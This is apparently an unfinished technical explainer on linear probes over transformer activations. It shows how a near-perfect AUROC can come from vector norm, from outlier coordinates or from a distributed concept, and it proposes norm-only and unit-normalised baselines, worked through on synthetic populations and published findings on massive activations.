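# Norm and Single-Coordinate Baselines for Linear Probes: Telling a Concept from Activation Magnitude

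## Linear probes, AUROC and what a near-perfect score is taken to mean

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on the internal activations of a neural network to test whether they carry information about a label. The label can be anything with two values, such as whether a statement is true, whether a word in a program opens a loop, or whether a prompt asks for help attacking a computer system. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the method in 2016, and it has since moved from research into products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag cyber-offensive prompts to Google's Gemini models.

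A probe can classify new examples almost perfectly if the network represents the concept behind the label as a pattern across many activations, which is what researchers often conclude from such a score. It can also do so if the activation vectors of one class simply have a larger norm (length), or a larger value in one coordinate.

### Activation vectors and the residual stream

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Successive layers update these lists, and a final step converts the last list into probabilities for the next token. The list at one layer and one token position is an *activation vector*, written h, and each entry is a *coordinate*. Even OpenCoder-1.5B, a small code-writing model discussed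 below, has 2,240 coordinates per vector.

Layers add to the vector and do not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step from one layer to the next as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ).

The attention block, Attn, moves information between token positions, and h′ is the vector after attention adds its output. The MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at any layer is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. This running sum is the *residual stream*, and most probes read from it. (The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) Below, *neuron* means a hidden unit inside an MLP block, not an entry of the residual stream.

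### Training and testing a probe

A linear probe turns an activation vector into one number, its score:

s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b.

To find the weights w and offset b, the researcher runs labelled examples through the network and stores an activation vector for each, always from the same layer. The vector may come from one chosen token or be an average over all tokens in the text.

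*Logistic regression* is the usual way to fit the weights. It converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and searches for the w and b that minimise the sum of −log p over the positive examples and −log(1 − p) over the negative ones. In practice the sum also includes a penalty on large weights, and many researchers first standardise each coordinate to mean zero and unit variance across the dataset. This puts the coordinates on a common scale, but the examples can still differ in length.

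The other common method, the *difference-of-means probe*, needs no search. It subtracts the average activation vector of the negatives from that of the positives and uses the result as w. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) sets the boundary at the midpoint between the two projected class means and compares this probe with logistic regression, on the reasoning that a probe without fitted weights shows whether the signal is a plain geometric property of the space. The two methods can give different results because logistic regression can give less weight to noisy coordinates or use how two coordinates vary together, while the difference of means ignores both.

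A score from either method means little on the data used to fit the weights. In a space of d coordinates, a linear classifier can fit any labelling of d + 1 points, unless the points lie in some special arrangement. With 2,240 coordinates and a few hundred examples, a perfect training score is guaranteed. Researchers therefore score the probe on *held-out* data, for example by setting aside a fifth of the examples, or by rotating through five such splits and averaging the scores.

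### AUROC

The most common measure of a probe's performance on held-out data is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive example receives a higher score than a random negative one, which is how *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) defines it. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

Suppose a probe gives three positives the scores 2.1, 0.9 and −0.2, and three negatives the scores 0.4, −0.5 and −1.3. Pairing each positive with each negative gives nine pairs. A pair counts 1 if the positive scores higher, 0 if it scores lower, and one half if they tie.

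| Positive's score | against 0.4 | against −0.5 | against −1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Eight pairs out of nine come out right, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.889.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so applying a strictly increasing function to all six does not change it. Exponentiating them gives 8.17, 2.46 and 0.82 for the positives and 1.49, 0.61 and 0.27 for the negatives, and the same single pair is still in the wrong order. Adding the offset b, multiplying w by a positive constant, or applying the logistic function therefore has no effect on AUROC. Similarly, scoring examples by vector length gives the same AUROC as scoring them by squared length. A strictly decreasing function reverses every pair and turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so a score with an AUROC of 0.05 separates the classes as well as one with 0.95.

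AUROC stays the same when one strictly increasing function is applied to every score, but it can change when each score is multiplied by a different factor. For example, if a positive example scores 0.9 and a negative example scores 0.4, and their activation vectors have lengths 3 and 1, dividing each score by its vector's length gives 0.3 and 0.4, which reverses their order. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) relies on the related fact that softmax confidence depends on a network's whole output vector, so changing the scale of the outputs can reorder examples and change the AUROC.

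For bell-shaped scores there is a formula. Let the positives' scores follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ₊, the negatives' a Gaussian with mean μ₋, both with standard deviation σ. The difference between one random positive and one random negative is then Gaussian as well, with mean μ₊ − μ₋ and standard deviation σ√2. AUROC is the probability that this difference exceeds zero:

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), with d′ = (μ₊ − μ₋)/σ,

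where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. A gap of one standard deviation (d′ = 1) gives 0.76, a gap of two gives 0.92, and 3.3 gives 0.99. Everything from 3.3 upwards shares the last hundredth of the scale. Accuracy is a little less cramped: at d′ = 3.3 the best threshold still misclassifies about 5 per cent of each class, and an accuracy of 0.99 needs d′ of about 4.7.

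Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, give a slightly more general form of the formula, for classes with unequal spread. They found that probe scores from Llama and Qwen language models were largely Gaussian within each class. A single coordinate that is mostly small and occasionally enormous (a *massive activation*) is not Gaussian, but the pairwise definition still applies to it.

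### Norm, direction and three ways to separate two classes

Any non-zero activation vector splits into a length and a unit vector:

h = ‖h‖·u.

The *norm* ‖h‖ is the Euclidean length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The *direction* u = h/‖h‖ has length one. The vector (3, 4) has norm 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8), and (6, 8) has norm 10 and the same direction. The probe's score, w·h + b, can be written as ‖h‖(w·u) + b, so it depends on both norm and direction.

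Two coordinates are enough to illustrate the important cases. In a *local code*, one coordinate encodes the label. For example, the negatives might form a small cloud around (−3, 1) and the positives a cloud around (3, 1). The first coordinate alone separates the classes, and the second adds no information. The centers of the two clouds are equally far from the origin.

In a *distributed code*, many coordinates each carry a small part of the information. Suppose, with just two coordinates, that positives are at (4 + t, 3 + t) and negatives at (3 + t, 4 + t), where t varies from example to example with a standard deviation of 1. The classes overlap heavily on the first coordinate alone, with d′ = 1 and an AUROC of 0.76, and the second coordinate separates them no better. The probe w = (1, −1) makes no mistakes, because the first coordinate minus the second is 1 for every positive and −1 for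 every negative. The norm cannot separate the classes, because they lie on parallel lines that mirror each other across the diagonal and so have the same distribution of norms.

Suppose instead that the negatives form a tight cloud around (3, 4) and the positives form one around (6, 8). All the points lie close to one ray from the origin, with the positives about twice as far out. A probe with w = (0.6, 0.8) scores the negatives near 5 and the positives near 10, again without mistakes. Dividing every vector by its norm makes the two clouds overlap around (0.6, 0.8). The classes are separated by a *difference in length*, and both probe weights are substantial even though the vectors' direction carries no information about the label.

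The held-out AUROC is 1.0 or very close to it in all these cases. Many weak coordinates together can also give the same AUROC as one strong coordinate. Suppose a hundred independent coordinates each shift between the classes by 0.33 of a standard deviation. Each has an AUROC of only about 0.59, but their sum has d′ = 0.33 × √100 = 3.3, which gives an AUROC of 0.99. A single coordinate with a shift of 3.3 standard deviations has the same AUROC.

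Trained networks do contain local codes, or something close to them. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studies protein language models, which process chains of amino acids as text. It matches single neurons to concepts by AUROC and, for certain concepts, accepts a match only at 0.99 or higher. Barez and colleagues trace the alternative, distributed codes, to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. They attribute its current popularity to the discovery that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes a neuron a poor unit of meaning.

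Its current form is the *linear representation hypothesis*. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, distinguishes a weak version, that networks encode some features approximately as fixed unit vectors in activation space, from a strong version, that they encode all or nearly all features this way. He considers the strong version almost certainly false for transformers. Under the hypothesis, the component of h along a feature's unit vector measures how strongly that feature is present. This differs from ‖h‖, which depends on the whole vector, including parts unrelated to the feature.

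### Why near-perfect scores are common

High scores are easy to get partly because small shifts add up, as in the sum over a hundred coordinates. Training and test examples also usually come from the same dataset, so whatever distinguishes the classes in training also distinguishes them in the test set. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a study of deception detection, trained a separate probe on each of its ten evaluation datasets with an 80/20 split. On nine of the ten, the AUROC was 0.993 or more. The study treats these figures as an upper limit on what a probe could achieve there and leaves them out of its main plots, which seems appropriately cautious. Ying and colleagues note that probes of this kind often fail on closely related datasets, and a change of prompt format or a negation can be enough to break them.

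*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) shows how completely AUROC can saturate in a study of Python code. Wilam examined OpenCoder-1.5B at checkpoints saved during training. For each of 164 Python constructs, such as a for loop or a call to len, he generated prompts in which the construct does its job and prompts in which the same token appears outside that role, for instance in a comment or a string. He then trained linear probes on the residual stream to separate the two sets. Each construct's prompts came from eight templates, and the test folds held out whole templates, so a probe could not succeed by recognising a template from its training data.

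On the untrained network, with random weights, the median accuracy was 0.653 and no construct reached 0.99. On the trained checkpoints, 145 to 148 of the 164 constructs reached 0.99, and the lowest was 0.902. The median AUROC was 1.000. Probes with shuffled labels stayed at 0.50, which rules out overfitting. Wilam also tried a harder contrast, between "for" in a loop and "for" in a comprehension (a one-line expression that builds a list), and the median was still 0.999.

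Between the earliest trained checkpoint, at about 4 billion tokens, and the end of the run, at 2 trillion, the median accuracy rose from 0.998 to 0.999. The network changed a good deal over the same period. For 16 constructs, Wilam switched off the neurons that responded most strongly to the construct and measured how much more this increased the model's loss than switching off the same number of random neurons. The median extra loss grew from 0.06 nats at the first checkpoint to 0.40 at the last, with wide intervals around both. The probe's accuracy could not reveal that growth, and it could not be used to rank constructs or layers. The probe's margin, the distance of a held-out example from the decision boundary, did change. Its median rose from 13.8 to 16.5, then fell to 14.8. Wilam notes that the fall begins where the raw size of the neurons' response starts to shrink, which hints that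 the margin follows magnitude but does not establish it. These results come from one model and one programming language.

Even with random weights, probes on the residual stream scored 0.653, well above chance. Wilam probed the hidden units of the MLP blocks for 31 constructs, and the median score with random weights was 0.802. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) argues from cases like this that the same raw probe score can be stronger or weaker evidence on different data, and that the input may already reveal the label.

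A near-perfect score does show that most examples in the dataset have the property the probe picks up. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) extends the Gaussian formula to data in which only a share α of the examples has that property, while the rest score midway between the classes whatever their label. The AUROC in that formula cannot exceed 1 − (1 − α)²/2, however far apart the classes are, so a score of 0.99 requires at least 86 per cent of the examples to have the property. Accidental differences between the classes, such as longer texts or a different final token in one class, easily meet this condition, which would be difficult for many concepts of interest to meet.

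### From a score to a representation

Papers draw conclusions of varying strength from high probe scores. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.998 on a synthetic benchmark. Its linear probes scored almost the same at each layer as small neural networks trained for the same task, and it concludes that the truthfulness signal is approximately linear. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) probed models that were meant to conceal a concept. The probes recovered the concept about equally well at layers 9, 18 and 27, which the paper takes as a sign that the concept is linearly present in the residual stream and not confined to one depth.

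A near-perfect held-out score is taken to show that a weighted sum of coordinates recovers the label, and from this that the network represents the concept as a distributed code in the direction of its activation vectors. The first conclusion is sound for data like the test data. The second also requires that the label stand for the concept rather than a *confound*, some other property that happens to differ between the classes, that the information lie in the direction of the vectors rather than their norm, and that it be spread over many coordinates rather than sit in one. The score alone can't establish these conditions.

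The usual supporting comparisons can't distinguish a concept from activation magnitude. Suppose two classes of activations lie on the same ray from the origin and differ only in length, with no overlap. A difference-of-means probe separates them perfectly because the line between the class means runs along the ray. A small neural network does no better than the linear probe because the linear probe already makes no mistakes. Both tests indicate a simple linear signal, but neither reveals that the signal is only activation length.

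## How a linear probe comes to read magnitude

A linear probe's score can rise with the norm of the activation vector, even though the probe cannot compute the norm, because it only adds up weighted coordinates and the norm requires squaring the coordinates. Whether the score rises with the norm depends on how the vectors are distributed around the origin.

### Vectors with a shared mean direction

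Write r for the norm ‖h‖, so that the probe's score is s = r(w·u) + b. Suppose the classes differ in length and in nothing else: the directions u have the same distribution in both classes, and within a class the length of a vector is unrelated to its direction. Let ū be the average of all the unit vectors, and let r̄₊ and r̄₋ be the average norms of the positives and the negatives. The average activation vector is then r̄₊ū for the positives and r̄₋ū for the negatives. The difference-of-means probe therefore has the weights

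w = (r̄₊ − r̄₋)ū.

If the vectors lean towards one side of the space, ū is not zero and the weights point along the mean direction. Call the unit vector in that direction m, and let c = m·u be the cosine between an example and m. When the positives are the longer class, the score is, up to a constant factor and an offset,

s = r·c.

If c is positive and nearly the same for every example, r·c is close to a fixed multiple of the norm, so the probe ranks the examples in almost the same order as their norms. Fitting the probe to the labels can produce this even if nobody intends it to read the norm. When the positive class has the smaller norms, the sign of w flips and the probe works just as well.

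Variation in the cosine blurs the match. If r and c are unrelated within a class, the variance of the score is approximately

c̄²σ_r² + r̄²σ_c²,

where c̄ and r̄ are the averages and σ_c and σ_r the standard deviations. The first term comes from real variation in the norms. The second is noise that the cosine adds, and it grows with the square of the average norm, so even a small spread in the cosine matters when the vectors are long.

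Transformer activations usually share a mean direction, which is called *anisotropy*. In *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, Mitra and Kumar (2026) model each token's activation vector as a fixed vector μ plus random noise. They cite a 2019 study by Kawin Ethayarajh for the observation that two random vectors from the same layer often have a cosine above 0.5. If the directions were spread evenly, the cosine would average zero.

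### Vectors symmetric about a centre

Now suppose that h and −h are equally likely within each class. Then the average direction ū is zero, both class means are at the origin, and the difference-of-means probe's weights are all zero.

No other choice of weights helps. For any w, the scores of each class are spread symmetrically around b, so the difference between a random positive's score and a random negative's score is symmetric around zero. The positive therefore scores higher exactly half the time, and the AUROC is 0.5, even if every positive is ten times as long as every negative. Accuracy can rise slightly above one half, because a threshold far out in the tail selects mostly long vectors. The AUROC is also 0.5 for two classes that are symmetric about any other common centre, since moving the centre only changes the offset.

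A small text classifier, built as an interpretability exercise, comes close to this case. A sentence encoder turns a short text into 384 numbers, and a five-layer network uses them to predict eight yes-or-no properties, such as whether the text mentions food, a colour or a country. One solver of the exercise trained linear probes on the 64 hidden units of the second layer. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.995 or more for seven properties, but 0.487 for mentions of a country. A small neural network trained on the same activations reached 0.987 for mentions of a country.

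The solver then assigned each text to the class whose average vector was nearer. This classified 49.5% of the texts correctly, about chance. The norm alone had an AUROC of 0.21, or 0.79 with its sign flipped, so texts that mention a country tend to have shorter vectors. The vectors behave as if they were symmetric about a common centre, with the country texts closer to it. That centre cannot be the origin, because hidden units in this network cannot be negative.

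Most of the difference in spread lay along a single direction, the one the linear probe for food used. The squared projection onto that direction predicted mentions of a country with an AUROC of 0.976, because country texts had projections near zero and the other texts had large positive or negative ones. A linear probe can therefore score at chance even when the two classes differ clearly in norm.

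### Three populations with nearly the same score

Three synthetic populations extend the earlier two-coordinate examples to 1,000 coordinates. Each has equal numbers of positives and negatives, and all random quantities are Gaussian.

In *population A*, one coordinate is an outlier, with mean 40 for the negatives, mean 50 for the positives, and a standard deviation of 3 in both classes. The other 999 coordinates are noise with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The best linear probe puts all its weight on the outlier. The class means are 10/3 = 3.33 standard deviations apart on that coordinate, so the Gaussian formula gives an AUROC of Φ(3.33/√2) = 0.991.

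In *population B*, the classes differ in norm, which has mean 50 for the negatives and 58 for the positives, with a standard deviation of 2 in each class. The cosine between each vector and a shared direction m averages 0.8 in both classes, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The direction m weights all 1,000 coordinates equally, and the rest of each vector points in a random direction at right angles to m. The best probe lies along m, so the score is the norm times the cosine, r·c. The mean score is 50 × 0.8 = 40 for the negatives and 58 × 0.8 = 46.4 for the positives. The variance formula gives 2.56 + 1.00 = 3.56 for the negatives and 2.56 + 1.35 = 3.91 for the positives. The AUROC is the probability that a Gaussian with mean 6.4 and variance 7.47 exceeds zero, which is Φ(6.4/2.73) = 0.990.

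In *population C*, every coordinate carries a little information. Each has mean −0.05 for the negatives and +0.05 for the positives, with a standard deviation of 1. The best probe sums the coordinates with equal weights. Its d′ is 0.1 × √1000 = 3.16, and its AUROC is Φ(3.16/√2) = 0.987. The class means are mirror images across the origin, so the norms have the same distribution in both classes.

| Population | What differs between the classes | Typical norm, negatives and positives | Best probe weights | AUROC |
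|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One outlier coordinate | 51 and 59 | All on that coordinate | 0.991 |
| B | Length along a shared direction | 50 and 58 | Equal on all 1,000 | 0.990 |
| C | A small shift in every coordinate | 32 and 32 | Equal on all 1,000 | 0.987 |

Only C is consistent with a concept encoded in the vector's direction and spread over many coordinates. Inspecting the weights would identify A but would not distinguish B from C, because their weights are the same.

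The result for population B depends on the cosine varying little. If the cosine's standard deviation were 0.05 instead of 0.02, the same difference in norms would give the probe an AUROC of only 0.92.

These scores assume ideal weights. Weights fitted to data contain errors, which lower the score much more in C. With 200 training examples per class, a difference-of-means probe would score about 0.990 in A and 0.988 in B but only 0.943 in C, because in C the estimation error over 1,000 coordinates is as large as the difference between the class means. A difference in magnitude is easier to learn from a small dataset, so if both kinds of signal are present, a probe trained on few examples will tend to pick up the magnitude first.

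### Rogue dimensions and massive activations

In Population A, one coordinate is about 40 times as large as the noise in the others, a mild disparity compared with those in real language models.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) took four early transformers (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet) and split the cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens into the contributions of the 768 coordinates. In the later layers, one to five coordinates, which they called *rogue dimensions*, dominated the similarity. In the final layer of XLNet, one coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others had a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.77. In two of the late layers, a single coordinate supplied at least 99 per cent of the average cosine similarity, so the shared mean direction in those layers is effectively one coordinate axis.

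A few coordinates can dominate the norm because the norm adds up squares. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, define the share of coordinate i in a vector as

p_i = h_i²/‖h‖²,

and these shares add up to 1. In population A, the outlier coordinate has a share of about 62 per cent for the negatives and 72 per cent for the positives, although it is one coordinate in a thousand. For XLNet's final layer, a mean of 180 contributes 32,400 to the squared norm and the other 767 coordinates together contribute about 460. The share of the rogue coordinate is then close to 99 per cent, and the norm is almost the same thing as the absolute value of that coordinate.

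Rogue dimensions are coordinates with unusual values across many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described a narrower and more extreme pattern in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, in which a fixed coordinate is enormous at only a few token positions. They count a value as a *massive activation* if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. In LLaMA2-7B, the four largest values at one layer were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, compared with a median of 0.2. All four were in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at two tokens.

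If a vector holds the two largest of these values, they contribute 9.27 million to its squared norm. The other 4,094 coordinates would together contribute about 160 if they all had the median value. Even if every mid-sized value in the layer fell in the same vector, the two massive activations would still make up about 96 per cent of the squared norm.

Sun and colleagues also looked for *outlier features*, coordinates that are moderately large at many tokens. They found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of these coordinates had massive activations. So a probe applied only to ordinary tokens may avoid the massive activations but still have some input coordinates on a larger scale than the rest.

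In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how massive values arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early MLP blocks write the values into the residual stream. Later blocks contribute 100 to 1,000 times less to the same coordinates, so the values persist until one or a few blocks near the end cancel them by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign. A probe on almost any middle layer will therefore have these values in its input. In Llama 2 7B, they appear at block 4 of 64 and vanish at block 62, counting attention and MLP blocks separately.

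The early MLP block acts as an amplifier. For the affected coordinates, its output is approximately

λ(v·h̃)²,

where h̃ is the block's rescaled input, v is a fixed trigger direction and λ is a large constant. The affected coordinates share nearly the same v, so they become large together and keep almost fixed ratios to one another. Most tokens have hardly any component along v and stay ordinary.

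Mao and colleagues dispute part of this account. It assumes that the activation function inside the block passes its input through almost unchanged, which they found approximately true in only one of six models. They attribute the massive activations to a single coordinate of the block's input. In LLaMA-3.2-1B this is coordinate 894, which had a value of 8.8 at the first token of a random sequence, while every other coordinate was below 2. When they fed the block random vectors, massive activations with magnitudes up to about 400 appeared in the output if they had moved the largest value into coordinate 894, but not if they had moved it into coordinate 0 or 1742.

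In both accounts, the output grows roughly with the square of the trigger once the trigger is large. This matters for probing because a class whose trigger is 10 per cent higher would have an outlier about 21 per cent larger.

The size of the outliers also depends on design choices that have little effect on model quality. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. The largest activation was 3,818 with standard settings, 12,275 without weight decay (a penalty on large model weights), and 520 with an extra normalisation step after each block. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, stayed between 9.8 and 10.4. A probing result on one model is therefore a poor guide to how much magnitude matters in another.

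Removing the outliers by redesigning the model is harder than shrinking them. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, split the residual stream of small language models into a scratch stream and a protected stream, with only the protected stream determining the output. An outlier formed in the protected stream too. At 290 million parameters, its average magnitude was 7.0 times that of the median coordinate, compared with 28.3 times in a standard model.

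Massive activations also occur outside language models. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports them in image classifiers, including a simple network with residual connections trained on handwritten digits. In one of these classifiers, ResNet18, the massive activations had no clear starting point and grew gradually from layer to layer.

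### Where class differences in magnitude come from

An outlier that takes the same value in every example cannot separate two classes. Massive activations are nearly constant at the tokens where they occur. Across 100 sequences, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that, in Qwen3-4B, the affected token's activation vector keeps a stable norm through the middle layers and points in nearly the same direction for different inputs. The outlier can therefore separate classes only if the probed vectors differ between classes in whether they contain it or in how much of it they contain.

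Token position is the most reliable cause. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* placed every item of a model's vocabulary at the start of a sequence, and in each of seven models more than 98 per cent produced massive activations there, though they rarely did so at later positions. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention blocks apply the same linear map to it in every prompt, and this map pushes it towards the trigger direction. Timkey and van Schijndel found similar behaviour in older models. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of tokens at position 0 had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 for tokens elsewhere.

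Averaging activations over whole texts can unintentionally make two classes differ in magnitude, much as comparing first tokens in one class with later tokens in the other would. In LLaMA2-13B, where ordinary values are around 0.4, massive activations occur only at the first token. The largest has a mean of about −1,278 and a standard deviation of 15. The average in that coordinate is therefore about −64 over a 20-token text and −51 over a 25-token text. If the texts in one class have 20 tokens and those in the other have 25, a linear probe will separate them perfectly with this one coordinate, whatever the texts are about.

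Leaving out the start of the text avoids this problem. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* averaged only over the tokens of the model's response and dropped the last five. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026), which detects claims that a source document does not support, also averaged only over response tokens, because faithful and unfaithful responses to the same document share the earlier tokens.

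In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear at the first token of a sequence and also at the first full stop or newline. This can affect a probe trained on the final token of texts that all end in a full stop. In a one-sentence text, that full stop is normally the first, so its vector should contain a massive activation. In a two-sentence text it is the second, so its vector should not. If one class contains one-sentence texts and the other contains two-sentence texts, the probe could separate them by magnitude alone. In Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-70B and some other models, Sun and colleagues also found massive activations at commas and at words that carry little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

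Token frequency also affects magnitude, although the evidence is thinner. The tokens that did not produce massive activations at the first position were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data. Their embeddings had stayed close to their initial random values, probably because training had seldom updated them. Vemula also cites earlier work that attributes outlier coordinates to token frequency during training. If one class contains more rare words than the other, the two could plausibly differ in magnitude, and a researcher can check whether they do.

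Text length affects the norm of an averaged vector even without any outlier. In Mitra and Kumar's model, each token's vector is μ plus noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. Averaging over n tokens leaves μ as it is and shrinks the noise, so that

E‖h̄‖² = ‖μ‖² + σ²d/n.

Mitra and Kumar tested the model on random vectors with d = 4,096, ‖μ‖ = 10 and σ = 1. With these values, an average over 30 tokens has a norm of about 15.4 and an average over 100 tokens has a norm of about 11.9, so longer texts have shorter vectors. The effect is smaller where μ dominates the noise, as they assume it does in transformers. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) similarly concludes that averaging over more vectors pulls text embeddings towards a global mean and reduces their norms.

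But a linear probe cannot use this difference. The component along μ averages 10 for both short and long texts, and only the spread around it changes. Both classes are symmetric about the same centre, as in the country example, so every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. Dividing each vector by its norm would let a linear probe detect text length, since the average cosine with μ is about 0.65 for 30 tokens and 0.84 for 100. An outlier at the first token breaks the symmetry because its contribution to the average always has the same sign.

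Real datasets contain such differences in length. Rathmayr and colleagues tested how well length alone separated the responses in their benchmark that contained unsupported claims from those that didn't. The AUROC was 0.712 for question answering, but close to 0.5 for summaries and for descriptions of structured data.

### What standardisation changes and what it leaves

Standardising the coordinates before fitting a probe replaces each h_j with

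z_j = (h_j − μ_j)/σ_j,

where μ_j and σ_j are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate j over the training examples. Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardisation was the most successful of the corrections they tried for rogue dimensions. Cosines between standardised vectors matched human judgements of word similarity better in almost every layer they tested. Subtracting the mean alone did not fix the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also had very high variance.

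Standardisation has more limited consequences for a linear probe. A weight w on the standardised coordinate z_j is equivalent to a weight w/σ_j on the raw coordinate h_j, plus a change in the offset. Rathmayr and colleagues point out that their whole pipeline of standardisation, projection and logistic regression reduces to one weighted sum of the raw coordinates. A linear probe on raw vectors can produce any score that a linear probe on standardised vectors can. Without a penalty on the weights, logistic regression gives the same predictions either way.

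With a penalty, the two fits differ. The usual L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. A coordinate with a large standard deviation needs only a small weight to have a given effect on the score, so it adds little to the penalty. The largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B has a standard deviation of 141, about 280 times that of a typical coordinate, so its penalty for the same effect on the score is roughly 80,000 times smaller. Rathmayr and colleagues standardise because the penalty would otherwise barely restrict high-variance coordinates, regardless of how useful they are.

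For Gaussian classes with equal spread, the unpenalised weights are the difference in means divided by the within-class variance. In population A, the outlier's weight is 10/9 = 1.11, and its square is 1.2. In B, where the spreads are nearly equal, the weight along m is about 1.71, and its square is 2.9. In C, the weight is 0.1 on each of 1,000 coordinates, and the squares add up to 10. Standardisation multiplies each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation over the whole dataset, which is 5.8 for the outlier in A and close to 1 for every coordinate in B and C.

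| Population | Sum of squared weights, raw | Sum of squared weights, standardised |
|---|---|---|
| A: one outlier coordinate | 1.2 | 42 |
| B: length along a shared direction | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| C: a small shift in every coordinate | 10 | 10 |

If a dataset contains both the outlier of A and the small shifts of C, a penalised probe trained on raw vectors will put more weight on the outlier, because it gives about the same separation for an eighth of the penalty. On standardised vectors, the small shifts incur a quarter of the outlier's penalty, so the probe will move weight towards them. How much weight moves depends on the strength of the penalty. With a weak penalty or a very large dataset, the choice of scale makes little difference.

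Standardisation hardly changes population B. Its long vectors are long in all coordinates, and no single coordinate has an unusual scale to correct. Dividing every coordinate by nearly the same number leaves the examples in the same order along m, and the probe's AUROC stays at 0.990. The standardised positives are still about 16 per cent longer than the negatives.

In A, standardisation removes the difference in norm. The outlier's class means become −0.86 and +0.86, equally far from zero, so both classes have the same average squared norm. The means are still 3.33 within-class standard deviations apart, and the probe still scores 0.991. A researcher who measured norms only after standardising would find no difference and could wrongly conclude that magnitude had nothing to do with the result.

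## Norm-only baselines and probes with the norm removed

Two tests show how much of a probe's score could come from the length of the activation vectors. The *norm-only baseline* scores each example only by its norm ‖h‖. The *unit-normalised probe* is a linear probe trained and tested on vectors scaled to length one. Both tests reuse the activation vectors stored for the original probe, so the network doesn't need to be run again.

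### Running the tests

1. Take the same vectors as the original probe, from the same layer and token position, with the same pooling and the same split into training and test examples.
2. Compute the norm of each vector before any centring or standardisation.
3. Compute the AUROC of the norm on the training examples. If it is below 0.5, use −‖h‖ as the score from here on.
4. Compute the AUROC of that score on the test examples and put an interval around it.
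5. Divide each vector by its norm, fit a new probe to the training examples with the same method as before, and compute its AUROC on the test examples.

The sign has to come from the training data. In the text classifier described earlier, texts that mention a country had shorter vectors, and the norm had an AUROC of 0.21 until the sign was flipped. Someone who chooses the sign after looking at the test examples will always report 0.5 or more, even when the norm carries no information. For an uninformative score, the standard deviation of the AUROC is

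√((n₊ + n₋ + 1)/(12·n₊·n₋)),

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With 50 of each it is 0.058, and picking the better sign on the test set would give about 0.55 on average.

A bootstrap gives the interval by drawing test examples at random with replacement, recomputing the AUROC, repeating this a few thousand times and keeping the middle 95 per cent of the results. If several examples come from one source, the bootstrap should resample whole sources instead. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) tested a probe meant to catch a language model overriding a text. The model had to split biographies, each containing an altered year, into single claims, and it sometimes silently restored the true year. Yen resampled people because several claims could concern the same person.

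A confidence interval measures only sampling error. In Yen's cleanest comparison, between 108 claims with the true year and 62 with the altered one, the middle 95 per cent of random directions in activation space gave AUROCs from 0.09 to 0.91 at the last layer. When a dataset is this small and regular, almost any fixed score can separate the classes by luck, so a norm-only AUROC of 0.8 would be weak evidence that the norm in particular matters.

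Yen also shows why the train-test split matters. The probe's training data came in pairs, two versions of one question with opposite labels. A random split often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set, and accuracy at layer 8 fell to 0.244, far below chance. Keeping the pairs together raised it to 0.56. Because the norm-only baseline fits only a sign, a leak like this distorts the probe's accuracy but barely affects the baseline's, which makes comparing the two meaningless.

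A norm-only AUROC can be near 0.5 even when norm and label are related, for example, if the positives include both the shortest and the longest vectors. A linear probe that picks up length through a shared mean direction could not use that pattern either, because its score rises or falls steadily with the norm.

### Results for the three populations

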